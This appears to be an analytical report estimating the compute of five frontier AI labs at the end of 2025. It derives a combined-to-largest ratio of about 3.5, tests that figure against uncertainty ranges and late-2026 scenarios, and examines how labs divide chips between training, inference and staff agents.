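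Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.76 billion of "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, most of it shared AI research. The total was close to OpenAI's $19 billion of research and development costs. Google's compute is also cheaper than OpenAI's, since it uses its own TPUs and pays no cloud company a profit. Both facts suggest that DeepMind's research compute was comparable to OpenAI's. SemiAnalysis goes further and estimates that DeepMind's training alone took roughly 40% of all Google's compute. That would leave little of the internal half for search, translation, self-driving cars and an advertising business as large as Meta's. This estimate is hard to reconcile with Google's own split, and Epoch AI's 57% is a compromise between the two.

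Whether DeepMind ranks above OpenAI also depends on the assumed deployment lag. With the one-quarter lag that Epoch AI used in May 2026, Google had around 4 million operating H100e instead of 3.42 million. If DeepMind could use the same 46% of that fleet, it would have 1.84 million H100e, more than OpenAI's 1.74 million.

The estimate for 2024 is even rougher. Google gave no cloud split for that year, so Epoch AI applied a single share of about 44%, with a range of 25% to 76%, to an operating fleet of 960,000 H100e. Epoch AI calls this "a fairly unprincipled guess" in its methodology.

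### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta trains and runs large neural networks that select which posts and advertisements people see. These recommender systems generate most of Meta's revenue, and they use chips that its frontier lab could otherwise use.

Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which an estimated 74%, or 1.72 million, were operating. Epoch AI assigns 52% of the operating compute to Meta's lab, with a range of 33% to 81%, or about 0.89 million H100e. It adds roughly 0.09 million H100e of rented compute, for a median total of 996,000 and an interval of 0.61 to 1.64 million.

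Meta's most relevant statement about the split came in early 2025, when it said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes recommenders. The frontier lab could still have received more than half of the chips, because the core business's share can also include non-AI spending. Suppose that 51% of all capital spending went to the core business, with 30% going to non-AI spending and 21% to recommenders. Recommenders would then have received only 21 ÷ 70, or 30%, of the AI budget.

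Outside analysts give figures closer to an even split. Some said on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added that year to the frontier lab. Meta then went on a hiring spree, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute", which might have raised the lab's share by December. The methodology calls the resulting range "pretty rough" and "vibe-sy".

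Meta has signed deals to rent compute from CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius, together worth perhaps $7 billion to $8 billion a year. Little of this compute was available by the end of 2025. CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 show that only its two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each provided more than 10% of its revenue, so Meta was then using at most about a third of what it had ordered from CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates a 25% chance that Meta had no rented compute running in December 2025.

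The estimate for Meta's frontier work at the end of 2024 has a firmer lower bound, because Meta said it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train its frontier models. The lab probably had at least that many. The median estimate is 248,000, with an interval of 124,000 to 480,000.

### SpaceXAI

SpaceX has disclosed much of what its two Colossus data centers contain. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 Blackwells, or about 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, equivalent to another 278,000. Together, the two sites had about 554,000 H100e.

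Epoch AI's launch post for the data, published in September 2026, estimated SpaceXAI's compute at 615,000 H100e, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000. The model in Epoch's methodology now gives 635,000 (587,000 to 787,000). Both estimates include chips outside Colossus, and the methodology puts these at 61,000 H100e. xAI rented 20,000 H100s from Oracle to train Grok 2 in 2024 and may have kept them. The current model includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was running by December, although satellite images suggest that the site was still at its first phase in January. The two estimates differ by 20,000 H100e, which is 3% of the total and much smaller than the uncertainty about any other lab.

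At the end of 2024, only Colossus 1 was running. Its first 100,000 chips had been in service since September, and Epoch AI assumes that about two-thirds of the next 100,000 were ready. Adding rented chips brings the estimate to 203,000 H100e.

### Chips that serve another company's lab

Counting chips by who uses them can still count the same chip twice. For 2025, the main risk is with Google's chips, because Google rents chips to Anthropic while running its own lab. Epoch AI excludes rented-out chips from DeepMind's total by guessing DeepMind's share of Google Cloud, not by subtracting the chips Anthropic rents. If the guess is too high, some chips could be counted for both labs.

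At the central estimates, DeepMind's and Anthropic's chips can both fit in the cloud half of Google's compute. If DeepMind uses 35% of that half, about 1.1 million operating H100e remain for other customers. Anthropic's chips other than Trainium2 total about 650,000 H100e, which would fit even if Google had supplied them all, and Amazon supplied some. If DeepMind uses 61%, the upper end of its range, only about 670,000 H100e remain for Anthropic and every other Google Cloud customer. DeepMind and Anthropic are therefore unlikely to both be at the top of their ranges.

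A different problem arises when a cloud company sells access to a lab's model and runs the model on its own chips. Microsoft does this with OpenAI's models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft do it with Anthropic's. The lab earns money from these chips but may be unable to reassign them to research.

The two labs treat this compute differently in their accounts. Anthropic pays for it and records all of the revenue, so Anthropic's estimate includes it. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips that Microsoft used. Before 2026 it recorded only its 20% share of the revenue, and since a renegotiation in April 2026 it has received no share. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's power figures probably exclude these chips.

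The amounts are large enough to change the comparison. For OpenAI, the Microsoft chips might add up to about 25%, or 0.44 million H100e. Epoch AI bases its estimate for Anthropic on the $360 million of revenue that the company reportedly shared with cloud partners in 2025. If the partners kept 20% to 40% of their sales of Anthropic's models, those sales came to roughly $1 billion, a little under a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Serving customers took less than half of Anthropic's compute, so the cloud services used about 10% of its total compute.

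| Treatment of cloud-hosted models | OpenAI (million H100e) | Anthropic (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| As each company accounts for it | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| Excluded for both | 1.74 | 1.07 |
| Included for both, using the high estimate for OpenAI | 2.18 | 1.19 |

If only the labs merged, it would be better to exclude these chips, because the labs would have little control over them. The estimate should include them for a project that also took over the cloud companies.

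### Leases between rivals in 2026

The lease that gave Anthropic Colossus 1 in May 2026 also covers part of Colossus 2. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's share prospectus, which says Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the total as nearly $45 billion.

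The arrangement has since grown. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes a series of SpaceX deals between May and October worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that two agreements will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The parties can give notice to end one from January 2027 and the other from March, so Anthropic could lose all of this capacity by the end of May.

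Google, too, has agreed to rent GPUs from SpaceX, taking 110,000 for $920 million a month from October 2026. They are probably Blackwells, which would make them equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. The startup Reflection AI has a smaller SpaceX deal, at $150 million a month.

These leases leave SpaceXAI with much less compute than SpaceX owns. By September, Colossus 1 and 2 together had about 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI had around 1.1 million available in mid-2026, excluding Colossus 1. Google's lease would reduce that to about 0.8 million, before counting whatever Anthropic rents in Colossus 2. New construction will replace some of the leased capacity, since Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027.

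Because Anthropic's notice periods are so short, a user count can go out of date within months, even if nobody buys or builds anything.

### Why spending is a poorer guide in 2026

Google's lease works out to about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for typical three-year contracts in August 2025. SpaceX's customers may be paying extra for chips that are ready immediately, but prices have also risen more generally. According to Epoch AI, they rose about 30% during the first months of 2026.

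This matters because most of the new information about Anthropic is in dollars. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, $5.6 billion of it in the second quarter, according to its prospectus (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year. That would rent 3 million H100e at $1.50 per H100e-hour but only 1 million at $4.50, which is fewer than Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic pays a mixture of old and new prices, so the actual number is probably in between.

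Anthropic's future commitments are much larger than its current bill. The version of its prospectus filed on November 10 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. This is 1.8 times its annualized third-quarter bill, which is consistent with rapid growth. The rest pays for capacity that Anthropic will use later.

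*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists Anthropic's minimum commitments to compute suppliers from an earlier version of the filing: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the chips, but pays only as the companies deliver them. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June Anthropic had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Another $213.8 billion of commitments depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or allow one side to withdraw. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that only $4.3 billion of that falls before October 2027. None of these contracts should count toward the compute that a pooled project could use now.

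Anthropic is also starting to bypass the cloud companies. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will provide buildings and power and run the data centers. Anthropic will lease the computing equipment for $125.2 billion over five years. If this grows, the distinction between labs that rent compute and labs that own it will become less useful.

### Capacity forecasts for the end of 2026

Epoch AI has published no formal forecast for the end of 2026, but several signs point to another year of very fast growth. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's capacity will more than triple, assuming newer chips provide more compute per dollar. Rental prices have risen, which reduces how much compute each dollar buys, but OpenAI's older long-term contracts should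 partly protect it.

Forecasts in gigawatts don't depend on prices. In May, Epoch AI cited outside estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Measured AI, a newsletter about data center construction, projects 5 GW for Anthropic in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. OpenAI's memo gave a lower forecast for Anthropic, 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for itself in 2027 and plans to have 30 GW by 2030.

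Suppose that both labs end 2026 with 5.5 GW and that all the added power feeds chips as efficient as the GB200, at 1,210 H100e per megawatt:

OpenAI: 1.74 million + 3,600 MW × 1,210 ≈ 6.1 million H100e

Anthropic: 1.19 million + 4,100 MW × 1,210 ≈ 6.2 million H100e

Epoch AI expects roughly fourfold growth in a year like this, which would take OpenAI to about 7 million. Anthropic's figure could be lower than calculated because some of its new capacity is Trainium. Amazon aimed to bring 1 GW of it online for Anthropic during 2026. But Anthropic has been catching up. Its spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI.

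Construction problems could limit both companies' compute. In the spring, Tangermann described reports that about half of the data centers due to open in the United States faced delays or cancellation. Money seems less likely to be the immediate limit, as Epoch AI concluded in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) after studying Anthropic's expansion.

Much less is known about the labs inside Google and Meta. Google expected just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to Google Cloud in 2026, about the same share as in 2025, but it hasn't said how much of either half DeepMind gets. Meta signed another contract with CoreWeave in April and may start renting out some of its own chips. The latest comparable estimates for all five labs are therefore still those for the end of 2025.

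## Comparing the combined total with the largest lab's

At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the most compute of the five frontier labs, going by Epoch AI's median estimates. Adding the five medians and dividing by OpenAI's gives the pooling ratio:

1.743 + 1.583 + 1.190 + 0.996 + 0.615 = 6.127 million H100e

6.127 ÷ 1.743 ≈ 3.5

Using the newer estimate of 635,000 H100e for SpaceXAI raises the total to 6.15 million and leaves the ratio at 3.5.

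A year earlier DeepMind was the largest, and Epoch AI's estimates for that date give almost the same result:

0.384 + 0.420 + 0.209 + 0.248 + 0.203 = 1.464 million H100e

1.464 ÷ 0.420 ≈ 3.5

The ratio held steady because the total and the largest lab's compute both grew a little over fourfold during 2025. That steadiness is partly luck, since the 2024 estimates are rough. If spending is a better guide to OpenAI's compute than power capacity, OpenAI had 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024. That would have made it the largest lab, and the ratio would have been 3.1.

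### Why five labs cannot reach ten

The combined compute of five labs is at most 5 times the largest lab's, and that of n labs is at most n times, because no lab has more than the largest. The ratio equals n only when all n labs have the same amount of compute.

The five labs' combined compute is 3.5 times that of OpenAI, the largest lab. With OpenAI's compute set to 1, DeepMind has 0.91, Anthropic 0.68, Meta Superintelligence Labs 0.57 and SpaceXAI 0.35.

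The combined total can be at least ten times the largest lab's compute only if that lab holds a tenth of the total or less. OpenAI held 28%. With OpenAI's compute unchanged, the total would have had to be 17.4 million H100e, 11.3 million more than the five labs had. Reaching it would have taken at least 19 more labs if none of them was larger than SpaceXAI.

Epoch AI knows little about Microsoft's and Amazon's internal labs, which could be large. If each had as much compute as OpenAI, which is surely an overestimate, the ratio would rise from 3.5 to 5.5.

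### How much the estimates could change the ratio

The estimates for individual labs are uncertain enough that a different lab could be the largest. Each row below changes one estimate and keeps the others at their medians. "Top" and "bottom" are the ends of Epoch AI's 90% intervals.

| Assumption | Combined compute (million H100e) | Largest lab (million H100e) | Pooling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
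| All labs at their medians | 6.13 | OpenAI, 1.74 | 3.5 |
| DeepMind at the top | 7.09 | DeepMind, 2.55 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI at the top | 6.57 | OpenAI, 2.19 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI at the bottom | 5.64 | DeepMind, 1.58 | 3.6 |
| Anthropic at the top | 6.65 | OpenAI, 1.74 | 3.8 |
| Meta's lab at the top | 6.77 | OpenAI, 1.74 | 3.9 |
| Microsoft's chips for OpenAI models included | 6.56 | OpenAI, 2.18 | 3.0 |

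The ratio falls when the largest lab adds compute, even though the combined total grows, and rises when a smaller lab adds compute, until that lab becomes the largest. The last row uses the high estimate of 25% for the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models. In May 2026 Epoch AI gave 50% as an upper bound, which would lower the ratio to 2.7.

Some errors affect several labs at once. If data centers install chips faster than Epoch AI assumes, DeepMind and Meta's lab both have more compute than estimated. If the share of chips in operation were at the top of its range for each company (88% for Google and 91% for Meta), DeepMind would have 2.02 million H100e, Meta's lab would have 1.18 million, and the ratio would be 3.3. An error that raised all five estimates by the same percentage would not change the ratio.

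The intervals allow a ratio between 2.3 and 4.6. The ratio would be 4.6 if OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's lab each had 1.25 million H100e, the bottom of OpenAI's interval, and SpaceXAI had 0.70 million, the top of its own. It would be 2.3 if DeepMind were at the top of its interval and the other four labs were at the bottom of theirs. Each extreme requires all five estimates to be wrong in a specific way, so each is very unlikely. Berg and Ho's figure of four to five times is at or above the upper end of this range.

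### Adding and dividing medians

Adding the labs' median estimates does not generally give the median of their combined total. Suppose two labs are each equally likely to have 1, 2 or 4 million H100e, independently of each other. Each lab's median is 2 million, and the medians sum to 4 million. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 8 million, so the median total is 5 million. It is higher because each lab could be 2 million above its median but only 1 million below it.

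The estimates for DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's lab are lopsided in the same way. Epoch AI publishes the inputs to each lab's model but doesn't estimate the combined total. Fitting simple curves to the five published intervals, and treating their errors as independent, gives a median total of about 6.2 million H100e, with a 90% interval of roughly 5.2 to 7.5 million. The correction to the total is therefore only 1% or 2%.

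The ratio needs a larger correction because nobody knows which lab was largest. OpenAI has the highest median estimate, but DeepMind may have been ahead if it had more compute than its own median estimate. The largest of several uncertain numbers tends to be bigger than the largest of their medians, so dividing by OpenAI's median tends to make the ratio too high.

A small calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Splitting each lab's range into five equally likely parts and taking the middle of each part gives roughly these values:

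OpenAI: 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9 or 2.1 million H100e

DeepMind: 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 or 2.3 million H100e

The other three labs' combined total stays fixed at 2.8 million, the sum of their medians. The 25 combinations give ratios from 2.8 to 4.0, with a median of 3.3, and 18 are below 3.5. Running Epoch AI's full models together would be more accurate, especially if it allowed for the shared errors. For now, 3.3 is probably a slightly better central estimate than 3.5.

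### Pools that include the cloud companies

A project that took over the cloud companies as well as the labs would have far more chips. Its pooling ratio would still be low, because Google owns so many of them. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI puts Google's share at roughly 25%:

71% ÷ 25% ≈ 2.8

Google's fleet is plausibly between 4.25 and 5.85 million H100e. If the other four hyperscalers' holdings stay the same, the five companies' combined total is 3.2 times Google's fleet at the low estimate and 2.6 times at the high one. Some people group the labs with their backers and pool the fleets of Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI, which gives a ratio of about 2.8. All the AI chips in the world combined would be only four times Google's fleet.

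Comparing the same chips with OpenAI's compute gives much larger multiples. OpenAI's figure counts operating chips, so the pool should too. With a deployment lag of one quarter, about 16 million H100e were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If the hyperscalers' share of operating chips matched their share of chips sold, they had about 11.4 million:

| Pool at the end of 2025 | One-quarter lag | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Two-quarter lag | Multiple of OpenAI's compute |
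|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 11.4 million | 6.5 | 8.5 million | 4.9 |
| Whole world | 16 million | 9.2 | 12 million | 6.9 |

The hyperscalers' pool already includes most of the chips OpenAI and Anthropic rent, so adding those labs' compute would count many chips twice. Adding SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave raises the one-quarter multiple from 6.5 to 7.3. The hyperscalers also control some chips they don't own. Microsoft, for example, rents compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains.

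A multiple of 6.5 describes a real increase in the chips available to one project, but it isn't the ratio of the pool to its largest member, because that member is Google, and OpenAI doesn't own most of the chips it uses. Much of the increase would come from diverting chips from other work. With a one-quarter lag, the five labs used about 38% of the world's operating compute. The rest ran recommender systems, smaller developers' language models, image and video generators, and models for biology and robotics, among other things.

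Even all the AI chips operating worldwide have only 9.2 times OpenAI's compute on these estimates, or 8.7 times without the about 5% that Chinese companies own. For the worldwide multiple to reach ten, at least 87% of all the AI chips ever sold would have had to be running.

That is possible, because the number of operating chips is a rough estimate. It assumes that every chip takes equally long to enter service. Epoch AI points out that if some take much longer than others, using a single typical lag can underestimate the number running. On the other hand, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months in early 2025, so fewer chips than usual were running. OpenAI may also have had less compute than its median estimate. If its compute were at the bottom of OpenAI's interval, DeepMind would be the largest lab with 1.58 million H100e, and the world's 16 million would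 be just over ten times that. Even then, the total reaches ten times the largest lab's only by counting every AI chip in the world, including those in China.

### How mismatched comparisons reach ten

The easiest way to get a multiple of ten is to count all the chips that vendors have sold and compare them with one lab's operating chips:

20 million ÷ 1.743 million ≈ 11.5

Without Chinese companies' chips, the multiple is still 10.9. But many of the 20 million chips were not yet running, and counting only operating chips on both sides brings the multiple back to 9.2.

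Choosing the wrong lab has a similar effect. The five labs' combined compute was almost exactly ten times SpaceXAI's:

6.127 ÷ 0.615 ≈ 10

Pooling would have given SpaceXAI's researchers access to ten times as much compute as they had before. But SpaceXAI had only about a third of OpenAI's compute, and the relevant comparison for the United States is with the lab that could have trained the largest model without a merger.

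It is also a mistake to add companies' fleets to labs' rented chips, because this counts many chips twice. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of 20 million H100e, or 14.2 million, of which Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta owned about 13.2 million. Adding the compute of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI would bring the total to 16.7 million, or 9.6 times OpenAI's.

The ratio also depends on the dates compared, because fleets grow quickly. The five labs' total at the end of 2025 was nearly 15 times DeepMind's compute at the end of 2024, and most of that difference came from chips added during the year. There is no evidence that the tenfold claim came from any of these calculations.

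### A scenario for the end of 2026

Nobody has published comparable estimates for all five labs at the end of 2026, so this report uses a scenario to test whether the ratio is likely to have changed much. The scenario starts from the December 2025 estimates and assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic add chips as efficient as the GB200, at 1,210 H100e per megawatt.

| Lab | Assumption for the end of 2026 | Compute (million H100e) |
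|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.5 GW, the middle of the outside forecasts | 6.1 |
| Anthropic | 5 GW, the Measured AI projection | 5.5 |
| Google DeepMind | three times its 2025 compute | 4.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | three times its 2025 compute | 3.0 |
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2, less the chips leased to Google | 0.9 |
| Total | | 20.2 |

20.2 ÷ 6.1 ≈ 3.3

The threefold growth for DeepMind and Meta's lab matches the growth Epoch AI expected in the world's AI compute in 2026. Google and Meta could each have given their lab a larger or smaller share of their chips. For SpaceXAI's figure, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at about 946 MW in November, which is 1.14 million H100e at the GB200's efficiency. Subtracting Google's 0.28 million leaves about 0.9 million, which is probably too high because Anthropic also rents part of the site.

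The same ranking shows why the two largest figures are hard to check. Anthropic's biggest site, the Amazon campus in New Carlisle, had about 1,037 MW, a fifth of the power assumed for Anthropic. OpenAI's site in Abilene had about 824 MW, 15% of the power assumed for OpenAI. The rest of each lab's power would have to come from many other data centers.

Anthropic's figure is the most disputed. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI estimated Anthropic would have only 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026. At the midpoint of 3.5 GW, Anthropic would have 3.7 million H100e, and the ratio of the combined total to the largest lab's would be 3.0.

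The two forecasts may differ partly because they measure different kinds of power. Parekh describes a planned Anthropic site in Louisiana that will draw 330 MW to deliver 245 MW of usable compute. If the 5 GW projection is also for total power drawn, then at the same ratio it corresponds to about 3.7 GW of computing equipment, which is within OpenAI's range.

Chip efficiency is less important. Anthropic said that nearly 1 GW of Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips would come online by the end of 2026. If all of these chips were only as efficient as Trainium2, Anthropic's total would fall by about 0.5 million H100e and the ratio would be 3.2.

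### Convergence and concentration

The ratio rises if the labs become more equal in size and falls if the largest one pulls ahead. It can also be calculated this way:

pooling ratio = 1 + (the other labs' compute ÷ the largest lab's compute)

At the end of 2025, the other four labs together had 2.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, so the combined total for all five was 3.5 times OpenAI's. If OpenAI had then quadrupled its compute while the others tripled theirs, the ratio of the combined total to OpenAI's compute would have fallen to 2.9. In the late-2026 scenario, OpenAI's compute grows about 3.5-fold, but Anthropic's grows even faster, so the ratio falls only to 3.3.

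With much stronger convergence, where Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta's lab all matched OpenAI's 6.1 million H100e and SpaceXAI stayed at 0.9 million, the ratio would be 4.1. If compute became more concentrated, with OpenAI reaching 8 GW (9.1 million H100e) by the end of 2026 and the other labs staying as in the scenario, the ratio would be about 2.5. Kim reports that OpenAI had identified more than 8 GW of capacity by April, but it might not be able to use all of it by December.

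Forecasts differ on whether Anthropic's power capacity will rise or fall relative to OpenAI's by 2027. OpenAI's memo has Anthropic reaching 7 to 8 GW, a forecast Quartz (2026) also reported, while Measured AI projects 9.5 GW. If OpenAI has 12 GW, Anthropic would have about 60% as much under the memo's forecast and 79% under Measured AI's, compared with 74% at the end of 2025.

Leases between labs can also change the ratio without changing the total. When SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, about 300,000 H100e moved from one lab to the other, which left the ratio unchanged as long as neither was the largest. If Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, each additional chip it rents from SpaceX will lower the ratio.

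The wider pools are shrinking relative to the largest lab's compute as the leading labs take a larger share of the world's total. If chip sales stayed on trend, vendors had sold about 42 million H100e in total by the end of September 2026. Assuming chips start running one quarter after they are sold, all of these would be running by the end of the year. They would amount to 6.9 times OpenAI's compute in the scenario, down from 9.2 times a year earlier.

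In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their share grows by a third each year, reaching about 80% within five years. If they divided that equally, each would have 40%, and the world's total would be only 2.5 times what either lab had.

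## How much of a lab's compute is free for training

None of the five labs could use its whole fleet for one training run without stopping all its other work. Serving customers takes a large part of the fleet. Staff also run models, increasingly as agents, programs in which a model works through a task by itself. Research takes another large part, and final training runs use only a small share.

No frontier lab publishes a full breakdown of its compute use, and most of the evidence is in dollars. Dollars are a fair proxy for chips here because a lab pays for a rented chip whether or not the chip is in use.

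### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. According to a summary of the estimate on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, $5 billion went to R&D and $2 billion to inference. Only about $500 million of the R&D money paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments.

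Serving customers took a larger share of compute in 2025. Based on reported figures, Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. No separate estimate exists for its final training runs that year, so the 2025 column below assumes they took about a tenth of R&D spending, as in 2024.

| Use of OpenAI's compute | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for customers | 29% | about 50% |
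| Experiments, data generation and unreleased models | 64% | about 45% |
| Final training runs | 7% | about 5% |

The table has no separate row for staff use of AI. Epoch AI describes the inference half as serving OpenAI's products to around a billion users, so compute for staff use probably belongs with the experiments.

A training run that lasts less than a year takes up a larger share of the chips while it is running than its share of the year's compute spending. A run that used 7% of a year's compute in 100 days would occupy about a quarter of the fleet during those days. OpenAI's $500 million covered several models, so its largest run probably took a smaller share.

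### Final runs as a share of R&D spending

OpenAI's 2024 figures could have been unusual. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared them with those of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both companies also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate how much compute each model took to train.

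The study, published by Epoch AI, converts each model's training FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu based the calculation on the H800 chip, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but weaker memory and networking. They ran it 50,000 times, each time picking a random price between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour and a random utilization between 15% and 35% for the main stage of training. They matched each spending period with models released a quarter later, since a company pays for a model's research months before the model comes out.

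| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's figure is the least certain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to 12.2%, which is too low because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing them. Z.ai's share may be too high because its R&D total leaves out the cost of hardware it owns.

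Denain and Wu also caution that they measured spending, not FLOP. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, so final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. The share of spending is more useful for estimating how many chips a project could free.

Three companies are a small sample, and only one of them is a frontier lab. But for final training runs to make up most of R&D spending, their share would have to more than double even at MiniMax and grow more than fivefold at OpenAI.

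### Anthropic's prospectus

Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's prospectus gives newer figures, though they need careful interpretation. Compute and infrastructure expense nearly quadrupled from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

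Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company's costs for the same half-year included $2.4 billion to serve customers and $9.7 billion for R&D. Kahn describes the R&D figure as computing and infrastructure costs, but it is larger than the company's entire compute expense, so it must include something else, most likely salaries and stock for researchers.

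The customer figure is still useful because it sets a rough limit. Even if all $2.4 billion paid for compute, serving paying customers took no more than 27% of the total:

$2.4 billion ÷ $8.945 billion ≈ 27%

That leaves at least 73% for everything else, which agrees with the headline of Downing's report that most of Anthropic's compute goes to R&D. But if Anthropic counts the cost of serving free users as marketing, free and paying users together took more than 27%.

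Kahn adds that Anthropic's cost of serving customers had risen 135% in a year, which implies it was about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, or up to 44% of compute spending. Anthropic appears to have shifted its compute spending toward R&D while its revenue grew fourteenfold, whereas OpenAI shifted away from R&D in 2025.

According to the prospectus, compute cost Anthropic $2.51 for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026, as Parekh notes. The research firm Sacra points out that this ratio covers all of the company's compute, not just the part that serves customers. It shows how much research the revenue can pay for, but not how many chips customers use.

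Anthropic leases chips from SpaceX that SpaceX's own lab, SpaceXAI, could otherwise use. SpaceXAI working alone could recover them only by ending the lease. In a merged project, the lease would no longer matter because both companies would belong to the pool. Canceling it would add no chips to the pool's total, since the count by user already assigns them to Anthropic.

### Inference for staff and their agents

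Until recently, a lab's own staff probably used too little compute for inference to matter, but at OpenAI that use has grown quickly. Median use of Codex, the company's coding agent, in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every one that a person in the research organization worked.

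*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) fitted a trend to the company's data. Growth may have slowed a little since then. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), dated November 18, puts median use at $2,400 a day, about four times the August figure. Monthly doubling would have raised it about eightfold by mid-November. The heaviest users reach $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

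These are list prices, and running the models costs OpenAI less. If 1,000 researchers each use an average of $7,000 a day, which is a guess between the median and the heaviest users, their combined use is worth roughly $7 million a day. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day, so agents for research staff would take up to 5% of that spending.

Four more doublings would bring that to 80% of OpenAI's present compute. Growth will have to slow well before then, or agents will start to take compute from experiments and customers. Agents may also increase the demand for experiments. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than ever before in the company's counts, which began in January 2025, although they also had more chips by then.

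A merged project could switch these agents off to free their chips, but people would then have to write the code and monitor the runs themselves. That would probably slow the research that a large run depends on.

### Training that consists mostly of inference

A lab can train a model by having it predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts a task, such as fixing a program or proving a theorem, often many times. A grader scores the attempts, the training software adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats.

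During reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at tasks, which is inference even though its purpose is training. Chips generating these attempts do much the same work as chips serving customers, so observing their activity would not reveal how a lab divides its chips between products and research. A company's accounts can separate the two by purpose, but someone who sorts chips into "training" and "inference" may count much of a lab's reinforcement learning as inference.

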